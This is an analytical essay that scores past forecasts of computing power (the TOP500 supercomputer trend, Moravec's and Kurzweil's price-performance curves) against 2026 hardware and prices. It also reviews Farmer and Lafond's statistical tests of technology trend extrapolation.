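The extrapolation gives about 21 exaflop/s. LineShine, the leading supercomputer in November 2026, sustains 2.198 exaflop/s, so the extrapolation is nearly ten times too high.

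| TOP500 list | Fastest machine | Trend from 2000 (petaflop/s) | Measured (petaflop/s) | Trend ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 8.0 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 152 | 122 | 1.2 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1,600 | 1,102 | 1.4 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | 6,600 | 1,742 | 3.8 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 21,400 | 2,198 | 9.7 |

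Most of the error has built up since Frontier appeared in 2022, when the trend was less than 50% too high. By 2026, the ratio of predicted to actual top speed had grown almost sevenfold, because the actual speed had only doubled.

A 9.7-fold shortfall equals about four years of growth at 1.8-fold a year, and the trend passed LineShine's speed around the end of 2022. But the top speed on the list has grown more slowly since Frontier, and at that pace it would take another 13 years to reach 21 exaflop/s. Which figure better measures the delay depends on whether the slowdown lasts.

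Dongarra and Walker gave the growth rate as 1.8 plus or minus 0.07, which implies a range of 8 to 58 exaflop/s in 2026, so even the low end was too high. Their margin describes how well the trend fitted past data and does not allow for a change in the trend. The slower half-century trend in the same article, a hundredfold per decade, would have given about 0.8 exaflop/s. That is too low by a factor of 2.8, but the error is much smaller, so the longer history was the better guide in this case.

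The forecast for the bottom of the list was further off. The speed of the 500th machine had been doubling every year, from 0.4 gigaflop/s in 1993 to 55 in 2000. Another 26 years of doubling would have brought it to 3.7 exaflop/s, making the 500th-fastest computer of 2026 faster than LineShine. The real one runs at 2.857 petaflop/s, about 1,300 times slower. A forecaster could have spotted the problem in 2001 with simple arithmetic, because the combined speed of all 500 machines was growing only 1.8-fold a year. If both trends had continued, the slowest machine would have been faster than the average one by late 2011.

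### AI clusters outside the list

The slowdown is partly due to a change in who owns the fastest computers. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", and the ten leading machines were the same as in June. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the combined speed of the list as 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4 percent in six months. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) points out that new hardware is going to AI data centres instead. Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and a company that runs the HPL benchmark on its AI cluster gives up valuable machine time for a ranking its customers do not need.

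In 2025 Epoch AI published a study of about 500 AI supercomputers, which found that the speed of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Roughly half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from using more chips and half from faster ones. Hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40 percent in 2019. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the growth rate is more reliable than any figure for shares of the total.

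Colossus could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is not comparable with an HPL score, but a rough conversion is possible using Microsoft's Eagle, one of the few large cloud systems on the TOP500. Eagle sustains 0.56 exaflop/s on HPL with 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus had almost 14 times as many chips of similar 64-bit speed, so it might have sustained nearly 8 exaflop/s if it had scaled perfectly, which large clusters never quite do. The 2001 trend gives 8.0 exaflop/s for March 2025, so the fastest computer in the world was quite possibly still close to the old trend but no longer on the TOP500.

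Colossus only partly vindicates Dongarra and Walker's forecast. They extrapolated the growth of scientific machines, whose owners did not multiply their budgets as AI companies have. Colossus kept up with the trend by costing more than ten times as much as Frontier.

Clusters have kept growing since. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, built for the AI company Anthropic, was running with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. Each chip can perform 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so their combined peak is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, almost exactly the figure implied for that month by Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time. The chips are spread across several data centres, so whether they count as one computer depends on the definition. If that rate of doubling has held, the leading cluster in November 2026 has a peak of about 9 × 10²⁰.

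The conversion to HPL works for Colossus but will not work for many of its successors. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but Blackwell Ultra, its 2025 chip for AI, has a peak of only about 1.3 trillion because Nvidia used the space for low-precision arithmetic. A million of these chips would have a lower 64-bit peak than Frontier but be far better at training AI models. TOP500 speeds could therefore stagnate for years while the computing available for AI grows quickly, and a forecaster who relied on the list would badly underestimate that growth.

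### The zettaflop

The next round number is the zettaflop, 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the workshop DeBenedictis organised in 2007, Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard said that such a machine, if anyone ever built one, was "surely many decades in the future". He divided the required millionfold gain over a petaflop into three factors of a hundred. Ordinary chip scaling would supply the first, optical connections might supply the second, and the third would need technologies that barely existed. By Kogge and Dally's figures, the energy used per operation fell more than a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, so the first and easiest factor has already been used.

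Kogge and Dally considered whether a supercomputer could reach a zettaflop on HPL in 2036, the date if the next thousandfold step takes 14 years, as the last one did. They judged it infeasible because it would need too much power. A 64-bit operation uses about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the arithmetic circuit, and they thought this might fall to 2 or 3. At 10²¹ operations per second, the arithmetic alone would then draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, before counting memory or communication. Smaller transistors would not help much, because the wiring between them has nearly stopped shrinking. Stacking circuits in layers would also save little energy. They thought a thousandfold gain on particular scientific problems was still possible, through specialised chips, lower precision and AI methods that replace part of the calculation.

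The four years since then support them. *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives LineShine's efficiency as about 52 gigaflop/s per watt, practically the same as Frontier's. At that efficiency, a zettaflop machine would need 19 gigawatts. Growth rates also support them. At the average pace since 2013, the top machine on the list would reach a zettaflop in about 2046, and even with a return to 1.8-fold growth, it would not do so until 2037.

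At lower precision the date is much earlier. If growth continues at Epoch AI's rate, the leading AI cluster will pass 10²¹ operations per second at 16-bit precision around the end of 2026. In 2024 Oracle was already advertising a cluster of up to 131,072 Nvidia chips with a peak of 2.4 zettaflops, but that is 18 petaflop/s per chip, which those chips reach only with 4-bit numbers. The forecast of "a zettaflop by 2036" is therefore out of reach at higher precision and about ten years too late at 16-bit precision.

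Kogge and Dally's objection also assumes that a public laboratory would be paying. A machine that draws a few gigawatts is far beyond any science budget, but Epoch AI projects that the leading AI cluster of 2030 will draw 9 gigawatts and contain $200 billion of hardware. By then, a company might have enough electricity for the arithmetic in a 64-bit zettaflop machine, but it would have little reason to build one, since its models train faster on numbers with fewer bits.

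## Forecasts of computing power per dollar against the record

Computing power per dollar, unlike the speed of the largest supercomputer, does not depend on anyone's budget. Moravec and Kurzweil both drew curves through a century of machines and extrapolated them to predict when an ordinary $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain.

### Three series covering a century

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several measures in sequence: addition time up to about 1944, then formulas that combine arithmetic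 speed with memory and word length, then standard suites of programs.

Errors at each join in the chained index could have built up over a gain of several hundred billionfold. To check for this, a colleague of Nordhaus ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The direct result was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times manual speed. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, only 13 percent lower.

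By this measure, computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. Using a regression, Nordhaus estimated that the trend broke in about 1944. Before then, the cost fell only 0.6 percent a year, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the early data are limited. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable.

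Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Students in a New York University class on computer architecture supplied much of the recent data. Moravec rated machines that had never run a common benchmark with a formula, which Nordhaus reproduces:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

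The first bracket estimates how much information the machine handles per operation. The second is the average time per operation if additions are seven times as common as multiplications. Moravec used 32 bits as the standard word size. The formula does not refer to floating-point arithmetic, so his MIPS are hard to compare with a modern chip's FLOP/s.

Kurzweil's 1999 curve covers 49 machines. The first, dated 1900, is Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed but never built. Kurzweil fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend several times, and got a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a slight upward bend.

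These series are not fully independent. AI Impacts compared four long-run studies and found that two of them, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's, drew heavily on Moravec's data. A third used a collection of processor prices by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used in 2007 for machines up to 2003. All four put growth since the 1990s at tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be, because they shared some data and covered different spans of years.

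### Growth faster than exponential

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line. An upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter. Kurzweil put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year in the late 1990s.

A forecast that assumes accelerating growth is much less sensitive to mistakes about the brain's computing power. In 2005 Kurzweil argued that if his estimate of that power were a thousand times too low, the main event he predicted would be only about eight years late. At the steady 1.49-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the same mistake would delay it by 17 years.

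Nordhaus's figures support acceleration only weakly. The annual rate of cost decline fell in every decade from 1945 to 1985, then more than tripled, then fell again. There was almost no progress before 1944 and rapid progress afterwards, so a single curve drawn through both periods will bend upward even if progress accelerated in neither. The sources also disagree most about the pre-war years. Moravec estimated that mechanical calculators were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, while Nordhaus found the best pre-war machines only 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

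Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) in the 2020s. A steady doubling every year would have been more than enough to reach that level, so the forecast did not require doubling times to keep shrinking, though Moravec thought the graph suggested they might.

Kurzweil also assumed a doubling every year. His 1999 forecast started from $2,000 of neural-network chips, which in 1997 could perform about 2 billion "connection calculations" per second. Twenty-three doublings brought this to about 2 × 10¹⁶ per second by 2020, which matched his 1999 estimate for the brain. That figure is for $2,000 of hardware, so reaching it for $1,000 takes one more doubling. He expected an ordinary $1,000 computer, less suited to such work, to reach that speed in 2025.

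In 2005 Kurzweil lowered the target to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His chart showed $1,000 buying that much by 2025, and he argued that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could bring the date forward to about 2020. According to Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he based the 2020 date on the semiconductor industry's projections, which at the time greatly overestimated clock speeds.

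Kurzweil's forecasts for later dates are harder to score. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) cites the 2005 book as predicting that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, which implies nearly fivefold growth a year. Elsewhere, the book predicts that $1,000 of computing will match about a thousand brains by 2030, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second. That is a hundred times the other figure for about the same date, so readers could reasonably score the book differently in 2030 depending on which figure they use.

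Kurzweil made an even bolder forecast in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He said computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since his student days and "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". That requires a doubling every ten months, or a gain of about 1.3 million-fold by 2026. At the average pace Epoch AI found for GPUs, a doubling every 2.46 years, the gain over those 17 years would be about 120-fold. Comparing 4-bit operations in 2026 with 32-bit ones in 2009 multiplies that gain by about 16, but the forecast is still roughly 700 times too high.

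### The slowdown

By 2009 Moravec had pushed his date back to 20 or 30 years from then. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that he seemed to think cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but it finds no evidence of a slowdown.

Moravec's original curve was still fairly accurate six years later. Grace (2015) read about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 off the curve for 2015 and converted it to $1 per billion FLOP/s, compared with an estimated market price of $3. AI Impacts later found that GPUs were much cheaper than the other hardware it checked, so the best available price in 2015 was probably below $3. It may have been below $1, which would make the curve too pessimistic. But the curve had to rise another 43-fold by about 2020 to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and GPU performance per dollar, at its average pace, improves only about fourfold in five years.

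AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used the theoretical 32-bit speeds and launch prices of graphics cards and similar processors, and found that computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. Archived lists of the best-value cards from Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests, gave a tenfold gain every 12 years. Neither dataset showed progress slowing further between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown had happened by 2011.

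AI Impacts' researchers admitted that their procedure favours believable errors, because they kept getting unbelievable results and then looking for the mistake. They also dropped the 64-bit figures, which had shown no progress for five years and then got worse, so anyone who measured progress by 64-bit speed would have concluded that it had stopped. Many of the cards ran 64-bit arithmetic up to 32 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic, or apparently could not do it at all, because games and AI do not need it.

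The table shows these results on one scale. The rows up to 2006 come from Nordhaus's regression, and the later rows come from Epoch AI and AI Impacts.

| Period | Hardware | Years for a tenfold gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers of all kinds | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers of all kinds | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers of all kinds | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers of all kinds | 10.7 |
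| 1985–1995 | Computers of all kinds | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers of all kinds | 3.8 |
| 2006–2021 | GPUs | 8.2 |
| 2011–2017 | Best-value GPUs | 10 to 16 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 5.8 |

Moravec and Kurzweil both wrote in the late 1990s, near the end of the fastest stretch of growth on record, and assumed that pace was normal. People who extended the supercomputer curve in 2008 made the same mistake. Growth from 1975 to 1985 had been about as slow as it would be in the 2010s, a sign that fast growth might not last.

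### AI chips and the memory shortage

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is better. It covers the performance per dollar that buyers of AI chips got in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips weighted by sales. Performance per dollar rose by an average of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

The study accounts for precision by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, so the 49 percent does not come from simply switching to shorter numbers. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025.

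Three years is a short period, and most of the gain came from one new generation of chips. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But a longer comparison gives the same pace, a doubling about every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times faster, a 37-fold gain per dollar.

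Epoch AI's series ends just before prices jumped. The US price of the RTX 5070, a mid-range Nvidia graphics card, rose from $480 in November 2025 to $550 by February, according to TechSpot (2026). Prices then rose much faster, and TechSpot's survey from the end of October, *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), found a 35 percent increase in three months. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported that the RTX 5080 had reached twice its $999 list price.

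The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. According to The Next Web, the card makers Asus and Gigabyte blamed the shortage when they raised prices in January, and they later raised them again. The Shortcut's *Nvidia RTX 5090 could cost $5000 soon* attributes the shortage to demand from AI data centres. If that is right, the AI boom has made computing more expensive for everyone else. Moravec had considered market forces, but he saw competition in the chip industry driving costs down.

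A threefold price rise cancels nearly three years of progress at 49 percent a year, but the rise may be temporary. Large AI companies also negotiate their own prices, so it may affect them less than graphics card prices suggest.

### What $1,000 buys in late 2026

Nvidia's RTX 5090 is the company's fastest consumer graphics card. The specifications in Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* list 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 GHz. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, so the peak speed at 32 bits is:

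21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The card is 64 times slower at 64 bits because it has one 64-bit unit for every 64 ordinary cores. At low precision it uses separate circuits for multiplying matrices, which reach about 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Nvidia advertises twice the 4-bit figure, 3.352 × 10¹⁵, by assuming that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

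The launch price was $1,999. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) gives the September price, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* puts the cheapest air-cooled cards at at least three times the list price. The table therefore uses $6,000 as the real price. The last two columns compare the speed at that price with Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second, counting one operation as one instruction or calculation.

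| Precision | Speed per $1,000 at list price | Speed per $1,000 at real price | Against Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Against Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 370 times too slow | 37,000 times too slow |
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 5.7 times too slow | 570 times too slow |
| 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 times faster | 72 times too slow |
| 4-bit | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 times faster | 36 times too slow |

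Moravec's forecast is right at 8 or 4 bits, a few times too high at 32 bits, and hopeless at 64.

The result also depends on how many instructions are treated as equivalent to one FLOP. Nordhaus equates one MIPS with 150 million units of manual computing and one FLOP with 475 units, or about 3.2 instructions per FLOP. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted data on real processors and found that FLOP/s rises as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so the number of instructions per FLOP rises with speed. Starting from Grace's conversion and applying that exponent gives about 3.5 instructions per FLOP at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, close to Nordhaus's ratio. On a GPU, however, a single instruction can do a multiplication and an addition together, which manufacturers count as two FLOP, so one FLOP is equivalent to only half an instruction.

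This table gives the instructions per second that $1,000 buys at the real price, as a multiple of Moravec's forecast. A value above 1 means the forecast has come true.

| Instructions per FLOP | 64-bit | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3.2 | 0.009 | 0.55 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Moravec's forecast is correct in five of the twelve combinations. Using the list price triples every value and raises the number to seven. Adjusting for inflation could add another, since $1,000 in 1998 bought roughly what $2,000 buys today.

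The 32-bit column best matches what Moravec meant, because his standard instruction worked on a 32-bit word. In that column, the forecast is too high by a factor of 2 to 11 at the real price. The choice of card matters less, since an RTX 5080 at $2,000 delivers about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at 32 bits, 60 percent more than the RTX 5090. The forecast's error is small given that it was made 28 years earlier, when $1,000 bought roughly a millionth of the predicted speed, and the 2020s have three years left.

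But Moravec's forecast was for a whole computer, and a graphics card is only part of one. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell PC. Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec thought a brain-scale machine would need about a megabyte for every MIPS, or 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less, so the hardware has arrived, or nearly arrived, only if the memory requirement is ignored.

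This card falls short of Kurzweil's forecast at every precision. Even using the advertised 4-bit figure and the list price, and counting each FLOP as 3.2 instructions, $1,000 buys only about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the real price, and with computing power per dollar growing 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2036 at 4 bits and 2043 at 32 bits.

His 1999 version is the fairest one to test at low precision, because a connection calculation in a neural network is a multiplication and an addition that need few digits. At 4 bits, $1,000 now buys about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ of these calculations per second, around 140 times fewer than he forecast for 2020. Measured from his own starting point in 1997, price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years instead of every year, and that eight-month error, compounded over two decades, accounts for the whole shortfall.

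### Should the century-long curve be extrapolated?

Some people still think computing power per dollar is growing faster than exponentially. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) added AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which offered 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $270, to Kurzweil's chart and found that it fell on the old curve. A fit to the whole century gave a doubling time of 0.93 years and shrinking. Extending that fit to 2030 implied a gain of about a thousandfold, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

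The argument for the steeper curve is that each computing technology follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so a study of GPUs since 2006 covers only one such path and will miss the jump to the next technology. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each took over in this way, and forecasters who extended the recent exponential would have guessed too low decade after decade. The post concedes that the pattern could have broken in 2023.

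One commenter, comparing Google's AI chips with Nvidia's, objected that many published speeds are not directly comparable, even at the same precision. The post's table of recent hardware mixes 16-bit figures with 8-bit ones, and general-purpose circuits with circuits that can only multiply matrices. It lists Nvidia's H100, at $30,603, as delivering 1.29 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, an 8-bit figure that assumes half the numbers are zeros. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chip delivers about 2.2 × 10¹² operations per second per $1,000, which is 59 times less. At the average pace for GPUs, a 59-fold gain takes more than 14 years. Other entries are too low. The table labels the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed as an 8-bit one, which understates its 8-bit performance eightfold.

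This objection applies to the argument that AI chips are keeping the curve going, but not to the RX 7600, whose speed is a 32-bit figure. AI does gain from shorter numbers, but the gain is limited because designers who have gone from 32 bits to 4 cannot make the same reduction again. Our World in Data uses only 32-bit figures so that its comparisons stay consistent across old and new hardware.

At the same numerical precision, recent consumer graphics cards have barely improved in computing power per dollar. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,600 with 82.6 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, and the RTX 5090 followed more than two years later at $1,999 with 105 trillion. The gain per dollar at list price is 2 percent, and it is about the same at 8 bits.

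A former chip designer added a longer comparison from Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware. On that list, computing power per dollar grew a hundredfold in the six years from 1997, another hundredfold in the next nine, and another in the eleven after that, so growth was slower than exponential. AI Impacts has called the list "dubious" because many of its entries lack good sources. The intervals are therefore only suggestive, but they agree with the other evidence of a slowdown.

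Another commenter defended the curve by arguing that the cost of making computing power had fallen much further than its price. Nvidia reportedly kept 80 to 90 percent of the price of an AI chip, so competition could raise computing power per dollar tenfold. The chip designer answered that these margins don't include the cost of research, without which the chips would stop improving. AMD, which made the card on the chart, earned only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023 and had little room to cut prices.

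According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chip performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. So far, this matches the forecast of tenfold growth over seven years, which implies a 2.5-fold rise for that period. The steeper curve implies a nearly eightfold rise, even if its doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years. A new technology could still restore the old curve, but it would have to deliver roughly a 400-fold gain in the four years after 2025, at a time when graphics cards have tripled in price.

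## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation and of expert technology forecasts

Moore's ten-year forecast missed by a factor of two, and the supercomputer trend of 2001 was nearly ten times too high after 26 years. A few famous forecasts cannot show whether errors of this size are normal. To find out, Farmer and Lafond made thousands of hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer, and derived a formula for how large the errors should be.

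### How Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation

They began with a generalised Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Forecasters usually fit such a trend by regression, which treats each year's departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead treated cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes up the price of memory this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

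Each hindcast started from a past year and extended the average of the m most recent yearly changes from that year's cost. The result was compared with the recorded cost each year for up to 20 years, and then the starting date moved forward by a year. Because many of the series were short, m was usually 5, so each forecast used only six years of data. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

If a forecast looks τ years ahead, the variance of its error, in logarithms, should be:

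K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first part, K²τ, is the accumulated effect of future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The second part, K²τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m noisy changes is typically off by K/√m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ. The two parts are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the trend adds more to the expected squared error than future shocks do. Having to estimate K from the same data also multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it when m is 5 but adds only 12 percent when m is 20.

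The extrapolation to 2026 projected Dongarra and Walker's seven years of supercomputer data 26 years ahead. By this formula, nearly four-fifths of the expected variance comes from uncertainty in the estimated trend. If supercomputer speeds were as noisy as transistor prices, the typical error would be about 14-fold, so the actual error of nearly tenfold would not be unusual.

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in the data a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this autocorrelation by carrying a fraction θ of each shock over into the following year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, approximate its effect for long records and distant horizons by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

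The size of θ is uncertain. Averaging the estimates from individual series gives 0.25, which raises the variance by about half. Choosing the value that best fits the observed errors gives 0.63, which nearly doubles it. Without autocorrelation, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, but with θ at 0.63 it matched them well from one to 20 years ahead. Some agreement was guaranteed because Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, but one value would not necessarily have fit all 20 horizons. The higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for changes in trend.

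Forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record used for each forecast (m) from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they would if each technology had a stable trend. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

### Error bands for transistors and DRAM

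The price of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or about 39 percent, with a K of 0.24. A forecaster with 20 yearly changes to work from, looking 20 years ahead, would expect an improvement of e^(0.50 × 20), or about 22,000-fold. Ignoring autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the error is:

0.24 × √(20 + 20²/20) ≈ 1.52

This is a factor of e^1.52, or about 4.6. Dividing 1.52 by the yearly change of 0.50 gives about three years of trend. The table gives the same calculation for DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory, whose price fell by 0.45 a year with a K of 0.38. The last column uses the full autocorrelation formula with θ = 0.63.

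| Price series | Years ahead | Expected improvement | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 10 | 150-fold | 2.5-fold (1.9 years) | 3.5-fold (2.5 years) |
| Transistor | 20 | 22,000-fold | 4.6-fold (3.0 years) | 7.8-fold (4.1 years) |
| DRAM | 10 | 90-fold | 4.4-fold (3.3 years) | 7.2-fold (4.4 years) |
| DRAM | 20 | 8,100-fold | 11-fold (5.3 years) | 26-fold (7.2 years) |

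About one forecast in three should miss by more than the typical error. Even assuming independent shocks, the 95 percent range for the fall in transistor prices over 20 years runs from about 1,100-fold to 430,000-fold. That range looks too wide to be useful to anyone who needs to know the price, but an error of three to seven years in twenty is quite good for someone who only wants to know when the price will reach a certain level.

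Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Across the 53 series, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DRAM is close to that line, but transistors improved much more steadily than the line implies. A more typical technology improving at 0.50 a year would have a K of 0.40 and a 20-year error of about 12-fold, or five years of improvement. The transistor row therefore understates the forecast error for computing in general.

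### Where the error bands are too narrow

Farmer and Lafond give the lengths of these series, 38 years for transistors and 37 for DRAM, but not the years they end. Most of their data come from a Santa Fe Institute database, and the newest publication they list for it dates from 2009. The two series therefore probably end in the mid-2000s or soon after and include at most a few years of prices after clock speeds stalled.

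That omission matters. Suppose someone in 2005 had used the figures above to forecast the price of a transistor in 2025. Even if the price had kept falling by 0.50 a year until transistor costs levelled off in 2012, 13 flat years would have left it about 665 times higher than forecast. Measured in logs, that error is more than four times the typical error with independent shocks and more than three times with θ at 0.63. Under the model, the probability of a miss that large in that direction would have been a few in a thousand at most.

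Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, which count towards the measured errors. They argue that such breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting impossible. That may be right for technologies as a group, but a band calculated from one smooth series does not necessarily allow for a break in that series.

A later test on processors is weak evidence about long-range forecasts of computing power. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. Every later observation fell inside their prediction interval. But the forecast covered only four years, and transistor counts kept rising after the cost of each transistor had stopped falling.

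The choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They based this on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The results therefore describe technologies that did improve, while a forecaster considering a new one also faces the risk that it will not.

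Computing is only a small part of the test. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and four are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Long series also produce far more forecasts than short ones, and the 79-year series for American milk accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern. However, many of the forecasts overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than 6,391 independent trials would be.

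### Does it help to know how much the industry will produce?

The main rival to Moore's law as a forecasting rule is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production instead of time, and falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production. Figures from Lafond and colleagues imply a fall of about 44 percent per doubling for transistors and about 38 percent for DRAM.

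Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts with six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule based only on annual production, which represents economies of scale, was worse at short range. They dropped another rule, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, from the comparison because it forecast very badly despite fitting past data well, a standard sign of overfitting. The choice of rule mattered little overall, since differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the rules.

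"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" measured error as the gap between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of the forecast, which means that each year added slightly more error than the one before. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the yearly increase in typical error shrinks slightly instead, and the error becomes nearly proportional to the horizon once uncertainty about the trend dominates.

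The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate μ, then cost is a power of cumulative production, with exponent μ/r. For transistors, cost fell at a rate of 0.498 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.582, which gives an exponent of 0.856. Lafond and colleagues estimated 0.849 directly. Cumulative production is also much smoother than annual production, because one bad year hardly changes the running total, so predicting cost from it is almost the same as predicting cost from time.

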